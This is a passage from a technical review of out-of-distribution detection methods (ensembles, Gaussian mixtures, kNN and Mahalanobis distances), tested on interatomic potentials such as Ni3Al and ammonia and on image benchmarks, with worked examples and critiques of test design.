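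Müller and Hein traced much of the trouble to the length of the embeddings, which varied far more within and between classes than the fitted Gaussians implied. In most of these models, images with long embeddings got high scores and images with short embeddings got low ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Their fix, Mahalanobis++, normalises all embeddings to the same length, both before fitting the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no settings to tune.

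They tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five sets of OOD images. The table shows the average percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Detector | OOD images accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, normalised embeddings | 56.3 |
| kNN distance, normalised embeddings | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8 |
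| Relative Mahalanobis distance, normalised embeddings | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 |

Normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 classifiers. Two of the three exceptions came from a training scheme whose embeddings already had similar lengths and nearly Gaussian tails. This is good evidence that normalisation helps by correcting differing lengths and non-Gaussian tails, since it did not help these two classifiers, where both problems were largely absent.

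These results also qualify those of Sun and colleagues, who found that kNN distance clearly outperformed fitted Gaussians on ImageNet. Müller and Hein also found that kNN distance did better on a network with contrastive training, where it accepted 47% of OOD images and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 96%. After they normalised the embeddings, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 45%. At least for this network, the large gap came from the length of the embeddings and not from fitting Gaussians as such.

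The mixture came last, although it is the most flexible of the Gaussian methods. Müller and Hein report that post-hoc mixtures have so far not succeeded at the scale of ImageNet. They don't isolate the reason, but estimation error is a likely one. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, and a full covariance matrix for an embedding with 1,024 entries contains more than 500,000 free numbers. A single matrix shared by all classes fits each class less well but is estimated from over a million images. Zhu and colleagues don't face this trade-off because their embeddings have only 8 or 16 entries per atom, so the poor result on ImageNet is weak evidence against mixtures for potentials with small embeddings. It is more relevant to potentials with 128 entries and little data.

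For atoms, normalisation alone would also discard the length, which Lysogorskiy and colleagues kept as extra entries.

### High density is not typicality

So far, OOD inputs have passed because the fitted density was wrong. They can also pass when the density is exactly right.

Suppose the embeddings of familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The NLL of an embedding z is 117.6 + ½|z|². For familiar inputs, |z|² is 128 on average, so the average NLL is 181.6, with a standard deviation of 8. At the centre, where |z| = 0, the NLL is only 117.6, which is 64 nats, or eight standard deviations, below the average. An embedding at the centre therefore scores as more familiar than a typical training input.

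The density is highest at the centre, but familiar inputs almost never occur there because there is very little volume near it. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r¹²⁷, so most of the probability lies far out, where the density is lower but there is much more volume. Nearly all familiar inputs have lengths close to √128, or 11.3, and the chance that one has less than half that length is below one in 10¹⁷. Inputs with lengths close to √128 are called typical. A detector that flags only high NLLs will pass anything that collapses towards the centre, because the NLL is lowest there.

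The same applies to a whole distribution that is narrower than the training data. If OOD embeddings have the same mean but half the spread, their average NLL is 48 nats lower than that of familiar inputs. Almost every OOD input then has a lower NLL than almost every familiar input, so the AUROC is close to 0.

Eric Nalisnick and colleagues described the best-known case in 2019, using deep generative models, which estimate a density over the pixels of an image. Models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Part of their explanation was that the house-number images have similar average pixel values but vary less, so they sit inside the training distribution. Ren and colleagues adapted the relative distance from an earlier fix for generative models, which compares the likelihoods under two models.

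The arithmetic holds for any density, including a mixture fitted to embeddings, but whether OOD inputs end up near the centre depends on the network. Pixel densities are sensitive to smoothness and contrast, and training a network to classify images or predict energies may remove much of that information. The 2019 result therefore shows that OOD inputs can have a high likelihood, but not that mixtures on embeddings usually fail in this way.

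Müller and Hein tested this more directly on embeddings by rescaling one classifier's embeddings of OOD images without changing their directions. The Mahalanobis detector detected every OOD image when they doubled the embeddings' length, but accepted all of them as in-distribution when they halved the length or shrank it to zero.

The zero vector is not a class mean, so this case differs slightly from the example above, but the high dimension has a similar effect. The average squared distance of training images from their own class means is 1,024, the number of entries in the vector. The zero vector can therefore be far from every class mean and still be closer to one of them than a typical member of that class is.

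Some real inputs behave like this, such as black or single-colour images, which often cause little activity in a network and have short embeddings. Müller and Hein tested three classifiers on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests on the three classifiers, and Mahalanobis++ failed none. Across a wider set of classifiers, Mahalanobis++ still failed some tests, and for one classifier the number of failures only fell from 16 to 15. Photographs of unfamiliar objects often had longer embeddings than photographs of familiar ones, so a short embedding isn't a general sign of novelty.

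One remedy is to flag unusually low NLLs as well as unusually high ones. This would easily catch a point at the centre in the 128-dimensional example, but it would work less well in the small embeddings of Zhu and colleagues. The NLL at the centre of a Gaussian is 2.8 standard deviations below the average in 16 dimensions and only 2 below in 8 dimensions, so a low NLL for one atom is weak evidence that the atom is out of distribution.

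Adding up the scores of many atoms brings the problem back. If 27 atoms vary independently and each has 16 entries, their total NLL behaves like that of a Gaussian in 432 dimensions. A structure with every atom at the centre of the Gaussian then has an NLL almost 15 standard deviations below the average. A perfect, motionless crystal may come close to this centre if the training data are snapshots of a hot crystal. No snapshot looks like it, yet each of its atoms is probably near the middle of the range in the training data. A two-sided test would flag the crystal for its very low NLL, even though the network may predict its energy well.

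## Tests on hotter and rearranged atoms

Disagreement, distance and likelihood all have weaknesses that show up in small worked examples. Researchers test detectors on held-out regimes to find out how much these weaknesses matter on real structures. Three studies from 2022 to 2025 did this for potentials and compared an ensemble with at least one single-network detector. The detectors did well on most of the tests, but some of the tests were easy.

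### Building a held-out regime

The simplest method is to run simulations at a higher temperature. If an atom behaves like a weight on a spring, its average squared displacement is proportional to the temperature. Heating from 1,500 to 2,000 K therefore moves atoms about 15% further from their resting positions, and heating from 300 to 1,200 K doubles the distance. Unless the material melts, most atoms keep the same neighbours.

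A new crystal phase contains the same elements in a different lattice, so the distances or angles between neighbours change even when the atoms are at rest. The change can be subtle. For example, an atom has twelve nearest neighbours at the same distance in both the face-centred cubic and hexagonal close-packed structures, which differ only in the directions of some neighbours and in the more distant atoms.

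Swapping two atoms of different elements keeps the lattice but changes which elements are next to each other. In the usual phase of the nickel aluminide Ni₃Al, every aluminium atom has twelve nickel neighbours. If an aluminium atom changes places with a distant nickel atom, four of its new neighbours are aluminium, which never happens in the ordered crystal.

Researchers can also choose structures by energy. A molecule with squashed bonds or bent angles may lie 70 kcal/mol above the energy of its relaxed structure. At room temperature k_BT is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so a simulation with correct forces would almost never reach such a structure. A simulation with a faulty learned potential can still reach it if the potential predicts energies that are much too low.

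### A flexible molecule at higher temperatures

Zhu and colleagues made the first of the three comparisons in 2022, when they proposed the GMM score for potentials. They used 3BPA, a flexible, drug-like molecule with 27 atoms. Its shape depends mainly on three angles of rotation about its bonds (α, β and γ), which take on more combinations of values at higher temperatures. The researchers trained networks on 50 or 100 structures from a simulation at 300 K and tested them on structures at 300, 600 and 1,200 K.

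The tests compared a single network and a Gaussian mixture model with two ensembles of ten networks. The networks in the ordinary ensemble differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. The "diverse" ensemble kept three of these networks and added seven with other settings, such as fewer layers.

For the larger networks trained on 100 structures, the typical force error of a single network was about 35 meV/Å at 300 K, 71 at 600 K and 172 at 1,200 K. All three scores also rose with temperature. For individual atoms at 1,200 K, each score correlated modestly with the error, and the GMM's correlation was similar to the ensembles'. The diverse ensemble had a larger spread than the ordinary one but was no better at identifying errors.

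None of the methods could catch nearly all the high-error atoms without many false alarms. Zhu and colleagues found that high precision and high recall were hard to combine unless they lowered the score cutoff to about the 30th percentile, which flags about 70% of atoms. In a simulation, this cutoff would save few DFT calculations, because one flagged atom triggers a calculation for the whole molecule, and with 27 atoms almost every molecule would contain one.

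Another test fixed β and varied the other two angles over their full range. The three methods gave high scores to mostly the same shapes, and maps of the scores closely resembled a map of the molecule's energy. The agreement between methods supports the claim that one network can replace ten. However, all three scores may mainly reflect how strained the molecule is, which the predicted energy already indicates.

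The last experiment was a single round of active learning. Zhu and colleagues scored the atoms in a pool of unused structures from the 300 K simulation, ranked each structure by its highest-scoring atom, and doubled the size of the training set by adding the highest-ranked structures. They retrained the networks and compared them with networks trained after adding the same number of randomly chosen structures. The table shows how much lower the force error was than with random selection, averaged over three test sets with β fixed at 120°, 150° and 180°.

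| Structures at the start | Entries per embedding | One network with GMM (%) | Ordinary ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 28 | 27 |
| 50 | 16 | 13 | 27 |
| 100 | 8 | 24 | 23 |
| 100 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

The GMM matched the ensemble in three of the four settings and did much worse in the other. The results for the worst errors were less consistent. In the last setting, with β at 120°, choosing structures by GMM score almost doubled the largest error compared with random selection. Each setting had only one round, so small differences between the methods probably mean little.

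On the test sets from simulations at 300, 600 and 1,200 K, active learning hardly improved on random selection for any method. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the structures sampled at different temperatures. Simulations visit low-energy structures most often at any temperature, so the hotter test sets still contain many structures like those in the training set. They conclude that testing uncertainty methods requires sufficiently rare structures, and that researchers should first check that active learning beats random selection.

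### Small molecules, ammonia and silica glass

In 2023, Tan and colleagues compared ensembles and GMMs on three datasets with increasing shift. They also tested two methods that train a single network to predict its own uncertainty, but neither belongs to the three families covered here.

The first dataset, rMD17, contains simulation snapshots of ten small organic molecules. The training and test snapshots came at random from the same simulation, so there was almost no shift between them. The GMM did worst of the four methods on every measure of uncertainty, although the differences were within the variation between random splits of the data.

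For ammonia, the training set contained 78 structures with energies up to 5 kcal/mol, and the test set contained 129 with energies up to 70 kcal/mol. Here the GMM and the ensemble both ranked errors well and beat the other two methods on every measure.

Tan and colleagues think the change probably comes from a difference in how the test data relate to the training data. When both come from the same simulation, every test structure has training structures nearby. Small differences in density then predict the error poorly, because it depends more on how well the network happened to fit each region. When the test set extends far beyond the training data, the error and the distance from the training data both tend to increase with energy, so a density score can rank structures well without any information about the network's errors. The ammonia test may also have favoured uncertainty scores in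 general, because Tan and colleagues found its structures in trial runs by searching for high uncertainty.

They then used each method to improve its own potential. Instead of choosing structures from a pool, they moved the atoms of a training structure step by step to increase

p(x) U(x),

where U is the uncertainty score and p is proportional to exp(−E/k_BT), with E the predicted energy. The first factor keeps the search from drifting to absurdly high energies, and the second draws it towards unfamiliar structures. Two rounds added 40 structures to the training set of each method.

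To test the result, they ran five-picosecond simulations of ammonia at four temperatures between 300 and 1,000 K. A simulation counted as stable if no atoms collided or broke away and the predicted energy never fell below the true minimum. Before retraining, 50% of the simulations were stable with the ensemble and 33% with the GMM's single network. Retraining brought the two to about the same level, raising the GMM's share by 52 percentage points to about 85% and the ensemble's by 30 to 40 points to between 80 and 90%.

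The ensemble did better on another measure, the energy barrier that ammonia must cross to turn inside out. Ammonia is a shallow pyramid, and it inverts when the nitrogen atom passes through the plane of the three hydrogens. After retraining, only the ensemble predicted the barrier accurately.

The structures that each method added may explain both results. Most of the ensemble's new structures had energies below 30 kcal/mol, whereas the GMM's were concentrated between 70 and 90. A Gaussian's NLL grows with the square of the distance from its centre, so the search probably moved outwards. Training on very high-energy structures keeps simulations stable because the network learns that squashed and overstretched molecules are unfavourable, but it does little to help the network learn an inversion barrier of only about 5 or 6 kcal/mol.

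The third dataset was silica glass, with 699 atoms in each structure. The training structures came from simulations with low temperatures and slow deformation, and the test structures came from simulations with higher temperatures and faster deformation. All the methods ranked errors fairly well, and which was best depended on the measure. Tan and colleagues note that familiar and unfamiliar structures are much harder to separate in such a large system.

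Tan and colleagues ran ten simulations per method at 2,500 K, each planned to last one nanosecond. After the first round of retraining, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer, while the GMM's improved less. After the second round, both became unstable sooner than before, even though the errors on the test set had fallen. They conclude that the quality of new training structures matters more than their number.

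These simulations give good evidence about complete procedures, but they don't isolate the quality of the uncertainty scores. An ensemble moves the atoms with the average of several networks' forces, which is usually more accurate than a single network's. This may keep a simulation stable even if the ensemble's uncertainty scores are no better. Each method also had its own training data after the first round.

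### Nickel aluminide in four held-out regimes

Huang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of the three families in 2025. They trained MACE potentials on 480 structures of Ni₃Al, each with 32 atoms, from simulations at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 K. They then tested the detectors on four kinds of held-out structure:

- structures from simulations at 2,000 and 3,000 K
- a hexagonal phase of Ni₃Al
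- a cubic phase different from the one in the training data
- structures in which they had swapped two, four or eight random pairs of nickel and aluminium atoms.

The ensemble and dropout scores measure how much five force predictions differ. The GMM and kNN scores use one network's embeddings, which have 64 entries per atom. The table gives averages over five repeats. The AUROC measures how well each score separates held-out structures from familiar ones, and the Spearman correlation is between the score and the force error.

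| Held-out regime | Measure | Ensemble | Dropout | GMM | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Higher temperature | Correlation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hexagonal phase | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hexagonal phase | Correlation | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Cubic phase | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cubic phase | Correlation | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
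| Swapped atoms | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swapped atoms | Correlation | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The GMM and kNN scores detected both new phases almost perfectly but ranked errors on them less well than the ensemble. For the cubic phase, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.75, against 0.95 for the ensemble. These values varied by only 0.01 to 0.03 across the repeats, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the hexagonal phase, the ensemble again ranked errors best, but it missed some of the structures, with an AUROC of 0.94.

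A score can detect a new phase well but rank the structures within it poorly by error, because detection and ranking depend on different parts of the score. Suppose that changing the phase adds 100 to every structure's score, and that scores within each phase vary by only 5. The added 100 guarantees perfect detection, but the ranking within the new phase depends entirely on the variation of 5, which may have little to do with the error.

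Symmetry may explain why the ensemble missed some hexagonal structures. In a perfect crystal, the forces from an atom's neighbours partly or completely cancel. MACE has the same symmetry built in, so every trained copy predicts zero for the cancelled parts of the force, however unfamiliar the crystal is. A structure close to a perfect crystal can therefore have both a small force spread and small force errors, which would help the ensemble rank errors but make it worse at detecting novelty. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the ensemble's perfect detection of the cubic phase.

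The very high correlations at higher temperatures may partly reflect the mix of two temperatures in the test set, since force errors are probably larger at 3,000 K than at 2,000 K. If the set had equal numbers of structures at each temperature and every error at 3,000 K were larger than every error at 2,000 K, a score that separated the temperatures but ranked structures randomly within each would have a correlation of 0.75.

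Ni₃Al suits a density method because the training data has many examples of only a few kinds of atomic surroundings. The 480 training structures supply 15,360 atomic embeddings, all from two elements in one crystal. A Gaussian mixture can therefore closely fit the region these embeddings occupy, and almost any rearrangement of the atoms falls outside it.

### What potential energy alone can detect

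All four methods had an AUROC of 1.00 on the hotter structures. We can better judge how impressive this is by comparing it with how well a very simple score would do. The following calculation illustrates this for an idealised solid and doesn't use any data from Huang and colleagues.

Suppose that springs hold each of the 32 atoms to its own site, so that the structure has f = 96 independent coordinates. At temperature T, a coordinate q with spring constant κ has a probability proportional to exp(−κq²/2k_BT). This is a Gaussian with variance k_BT/κ, so the potential energy of the coordinate is

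½κq² = ½k_BT z²,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The spring constant has dropped out, so stiff and soft springs contribute equally. The potential energy of the whole structure is

U = ½k_BT (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_f²).

The sum in brackets has mean f and variance 2f. The energy therefore has mean ½f k_BT and standard deviation √(f/2) k_BT.

In units of k_B times 1,500 K, the potential energy of the 32 atoms at 1,500 K has a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 6.9. At 2,000 K both are a third larger, at 64 and 9.2. If we draw one structure from each temperature and subtract the colder one's energy from the hotter one's, the difference has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of √(6.9² + 9.2²), or about 11.5. The mean is 1.39 standard deviations above zero, so the hotter structure has the higher energy about 92% of the time. Potential energy alone therefore has an AUROC of about 0.92.

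For a single atom, f is 3 and the energies are too skewed for this approximation. The exact AUROC is the probability that the ratio of two independent sums, each of the squares of f standard Gaussian variables, is less than T₂/T₁, where T₂ is the higher temperature. For 1,500 and 2,000 K this gives only 0.59, not much better than chance.

| Temperatures | Ratio | AUROC, one atom | AUROC, 32 atoms |
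|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 K and 2,000 K | 1.33 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 1,500 K and 3,000 K | 2 | 0.71 | above 0.999 |
| 500 K and 2,000 K | 4 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |

The Ni₃Al test is easier than the first row suggests because two of the three training temperatures are much lower than 1,500 K. If all the temperatures had equal numbers of structures, potential energy would have an AUROC of about 0.99 for the whole test, so the detectors' scores of 1.00 are hardly an improvement. Real Ni₃Al melts at around 1,670 K. A small simulated crystal can stay solid somewhat above its melting point, but at 3,000 K it has probably lost its order, which would make those structures even easier to recognise.

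The calculation also helps explain the overlap that Zhu and colleagues describe. Their temperatures of 300, 600 and 1,200 K give ratios of 2 and 4. In the idealised model, the total energy of a 27-atom molecule separates 300 K from 600 K almost perfectly, but the energy of a single atom separates them with an AUROC of only 0.71. Most atoms in a hot molecule could therefore have familiar surroundings even though the molecule is clearly hotter. A network learns from these surroundings, so such molecules may add little to its training.

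A detector developer could add the predicted energy per atom to a results table as a baseline, which takes no additional computation. A detector that does not outperform this baseline has only detected that the atoms are hotter. The comparison makes sense only for structures with the same composition, and it would be less informative for a new phase, whose energy may be close to that of the old one.

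### Pooling over atoms

Combining the scores of many atoms makes small shifts easier to detect. In the idealised solid, the AUROC is approximately

Φ(½√f ln(T₂/T₁)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than x. Multiplying the number of atoms by four therefore has the same effect as doubling the logarithm of the temperature ratio. For a structure with 699 atoms, like those of silica glass, a rise of only 5% in temperature would give an AUROC of about 0.87. A potential would probably be just as accurate after such a small change, so a high AUROC in a large system may reflect a harmless shift.

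This also means that AUROC values from structures of different sizes aren't comparable. Mehdi and colleagues face a related problem with molecules, because the spread of predicted energies tends to grow with the number of atoms. They divide the spread by the square root of that number before comparing it with the error.

Averaging has the opposite effect when the change is local. Swapping two pairs of atoms in a 32-atom Ni₃Al structure puts 4 atoms on the wrong kind of site. Each atom has twelve neighbours, so the swaps alter the surroundings of most of the structure. In a crystal of 3,200 atoms, the same two swaps would directly affect at most 52 atoms (less than 2%). The average score would hardly change, and the maximum would rise only if an affected atom scored higher than all of the thousands of ordinary atoms. Perfect detection of swaps in 32 atoms is therefore weak evidence that a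 detector would find a rare defect in a large simulation.

### Perfect scores, small datasets and borrowed labels

On three of the four Ni₃Al regimes, the ensemble, GMM and kNN scores all have an AUROC of 1.00. Any value from 0.995 upwards rounds to 1.00, so one detector could make many times more mistakes than another without the table showing it. These results therefore show that dropout is a poor detector here, but they don't establish a ranking of the other three.

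Newer tests can also be too easy. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (Willow, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced a held-out test set called oBN25, which contains a phase at high temperature and pressure. A deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it. Milder shifts would be more informative, such as testing at 1,600 K after training at up to 1,500 K, or swapping one pair of atoms in a much larger crystal.

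The training sets in these comparisons are also small and narrow. A potential trained on only a few dozen ammonia structures or one crystal of Ni₃Al has a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. General-purpose potentials are trained on millions of structures, so a new input is more likely to combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

Mehdi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.229 on millions of molecules, compared with 0.76 to 0.98 for the ensemble on the held-out Ni₃Al structures. The difference in scale is not the only reason for the gap. Mehdi and colleagues measured energy errors, whereas Huang and colleagues measured force errors. The molecules were also new examples rather than a deliberately chosen regime, so the errors had no strong common cause such as temperature. But a user who applies a general-purpose potential to a varied set of molecules is probably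 closer to the situation Mehdi and colleagues studied than to the Ni₃Al test.

Another limitation is that Huang and colleagues calculated the reference forces on their Ni₃Al structures with PFP, a general-purpose neural network potential from the company Preferred Networks, rather than with DFT. They also used PFP to generate the structures. The "error" in their table is therefore the difference between two neural networks, and it is zero if both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

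The AUROC values still stand, at least for the kind of structures PFP produces, because whether a structure comes from a held-out regime doesn't depend on its label. The correlations are less reliable, because PFP may be inaccurate at 3,000 K or in an unusual phase, and its energy surface may be easier for another network to learn than the true one. Repeating the test with DFT labels on a few hundred of the same structures would show whether the ensemble's advantage in ranking errors holds.

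### Tuning the networks

A comparison between detectors also depends on the networks' hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of nodes in each layer and the activation function. Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) screened 16,250 networks to examine the influence of these settings in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*. They searched for good settings separately for five types of network on six small single-element datasets and one larger carbon dataset.

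They measured how closely each method's predicted uncertainty matched the actual error, which tests calibration rather than OOD detection. They didn't test kNN distance or a GMM fitted to embeddings. One of their methods, the mixture density network, has a similar name to a GMM, but it uses a mixture of Gaussians to model the possible values of an energy or force, not the distribution of inputs.

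To see which settings mattered, Wimer and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the calibration error from the hyperparameters. They then shuffled the values of one hyperparameter at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The width of the first layer was the most consistently important setting. The importance of the others, including the activation function and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), depended on the method and the dataset. They warn that if each method isn't tuned before a comparison, differences between methods may be due to poor settings.

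This warning applies to the dropout results for Ni₃Al, because Huang and colleagues used the default MACE architecture and only one dropout rate, 10%. Another rate might have worked better. Wimer and colleagues tried rates between 10 and 50%, and dropout still performed worse than the other methods on most of the small datasets, though they add that the best rate may lie outside this range. On the larger carbon dataset, dropout was not consistently poor. The use of a single rate therefore doesn't seem to fully explain dropout's weakness on small datasets, although Wimer and colleagues' networks used fixed descriptors and were much simpler than MACE.

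Tuning also affects how much an ensemble gains from averaging. Wimer and colleagues built their ensembles from the ten best networks in each search and found that the single best network was on average more accurate than the ensemble. This is consistent with the earlier formula, which compares an ensemble with its average member, not its best one. One well-tuned network might therefore provide some of the stability that Tan and colleagues observed with ensembles, but nobody has tested this on their ammonia or silica simulations.

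Even after tuning, the ensembles usually underestimated the error, and no method was best on every dataset and measure. But the ensembles did relatively well where data were scarce. The carbon dataset has 6,066 structures in 17 categories. Most of the structures are amorphous solids, and only a few are liquids or graphene sheets. The ensemble had the best-calibrated force uncertainty in every category except the two with the most data. Networks that predict their own uncertainty did better in those two, but they often severely overestimated the error in the sparse categories. Every category had some training examples, so this is a milder test than holding out a whole regime.

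## Shifts that the network's features do not record

On Ni₃Al, most detectors had an AUROC close to 1 because heating, new phases and atom swaps all changed the network's embeddings. Other shifts may leave the embeddings unchanged. The kNN distance and the likelihood under a Gaussian mixture are computed from the embedding alone, so two inputs with the same embedding get the same score. If OOD embeddings have the same distribution as in-distribution ones, any detector that uses only the embedding has an AUROC of 0.5.

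Partial overlap between the embeddings of OOD and familiar inputs also limits AUROC. Suppose 40% of OOD inputs have embeddings distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs, and a detector separates the other 60% perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and no detector that uses the same embedding can do better.

### Feature collapse

Training rewards a network for predicting its labels, not for learning information that doesn't help predict them. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell cars from trucks. A dog looks nothing like either, but the training doesn't require the classifier to learn the features that set dogs apart, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck.

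Feature collapse occurs when a network maps OOD inputs to the same region of the embedding space as familiar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial, points out that this leads to overconfident predictions on the OOD inputs.

An example with two features shows how it happens. Let each input be a pair (a, b), let the training inputs fill the square from −1 to 1 evenly, and let the label equal a. The network computes a one-number embedding z = ua + vb and returns z as its prediction. Its mean squared error is

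((u − 1)² + v²)/3,

which is smallest at u = 1 and v = 0. After training, the embedding is simply a. A new input at (0.3, 10) is at least 9 away from every training input, but its embedding is 0.3, in the middle of the training embeddings. Its kNN distance is practically zero.

An ensemble would not help here, because every network learns v = 0. In the earlier linear example, the models disagreed because the second feature never varied in training. Here it varies without affecting the label, so training removes it.

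Whether the collapse does harm depends on the true function. If the label equals a everywhere, the prediction at (0.3, 10) is correct. If b starts to affect the label outside the training range, all the networks are wrong, and their embeddings and predictions give no sign of the error.

### Networks that preserve distances

One remedy is to make the network preserve distances between inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), by Mukhoti and colleagues, describes a two-sided condition called a bi-Lipschitz constraint. For any two inputs x and x′ with embeddings f(x) and f(x′),

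K_L d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U d(x, x′),

where K_L and K_U are positive constants and d is a distance. The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from causing huge changes in the embedding. In the two-feature example, K_L = 0.5 would put the embedding of (0.3, 10) at least 4.5 away from every training embedding. The network would need a second entry in its embedding to achieve this.

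The usual way to impose the constraint is to combine residual layers with spectral normalisation. A residual layer adds a correction to its input, h(x) = x + g(x). If the correction changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, with c below 1, then

(1 − c)|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + c)|x − x′|.

Spectral normalisation keeps c small by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) uses this method because it is simple and requires few changes to the network. Mukhoti and colleagues then fit one Gaussian per class to the embeddings and use the density as the novelty score, so they need only one network.

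The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten residual layers may shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. The lower bound also can't hold for all inputs when the embedding has fewer dimensions than the input, such as when a network reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to 512 activations. At best, it can hold for inputs that resemble real images.

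The choice of distance is another difficulty. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance, which may be a poor measure of similarity between high-dimensional inputs. For atoms, Euclidean distance between raw coordinates would be the wrong measure, because rotating a structure changes its coordinates. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) adds that spectral normalisation works only in networks with residual layers.

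In tests on images, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved OOD detection on simple tasks but gave no significant gain on more complex ones. Training the network to reconstruct its input from the embedding still left some features completely collapsed. Preserving all distances equally may partly explain the limited gains in detection, because it also preserves variation unrelated to the shift.

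### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty comes from missing information. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the OOD class. The embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues then examined four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of familiar images from those of OOD images, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. This supervised probe estimates how well a detector could perform if it were trained on examples of the OOD images. Even the probe made errors on difficult OOD images, and they attribute these errors to features that familiar and OOD images share.

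A second source of error is irrelevant features. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the combined familiar and OOD embeddings varied most, and kept only as many as gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, it closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the probe. But choosing the directions required OOD examples, and the best 32 directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on two others.

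A better density model doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class and then gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse while OOD detection steadily improved. They explain this with a one-dimensional example where familiar data have mean 0, OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The correct density for the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also treats very negative values as novel. A Gaussian centred far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly but ranks inputs from left to right, which gives 0.92, though choosing it requires knowing which side the OOD data lie on.

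The evidence from Li and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that classifiers trained only on familiar classes are fundamentally unsuited to OOD detection. They call the probe's error irreducible, but the probe is linear and reads only the final embedding. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that the probe misses, and earlier layers may retain information that the last one has lost, which would fit the gains that Lee and colleagues made by combining layers. For the largest network Li and colleagues tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the error from indistinguishable features was still above 5% on a hard dataset, which rules out perfect detection but not useful detection.

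Adding a class for "anything else" is an obvious alternative. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### What image benchmarks led people to expect

Despite these limits, detectors do fairly well on standard image tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares about 40 methods on common datasets. It divides the OOD data into near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, and far-OOD images, which are easier to distinguish. For CIFAR-10, near-OOD images show other everyday objects, and far-OOD images include digits and textures. The table gives AUROCs for five detectors on ordinary classifiers. Activation shaping (ASH) sets most of the embedding's entries to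 zero before computing the classifier's output.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| kNN distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

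No method was best on every benchmark. ASH was the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The gap between near and far datasets exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet datasets into these groups by how well existing detectors did on them.

Results from 2026 depend on the network in the same way. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on Swin-T, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and ASH had an average AUROC of 0.45, below chance. The paper's own score had an average false-positive rate of 39%, compared with 52% for kNN distance. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and reached an AUROC of 0.97 on textures but only 0.84 on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset.

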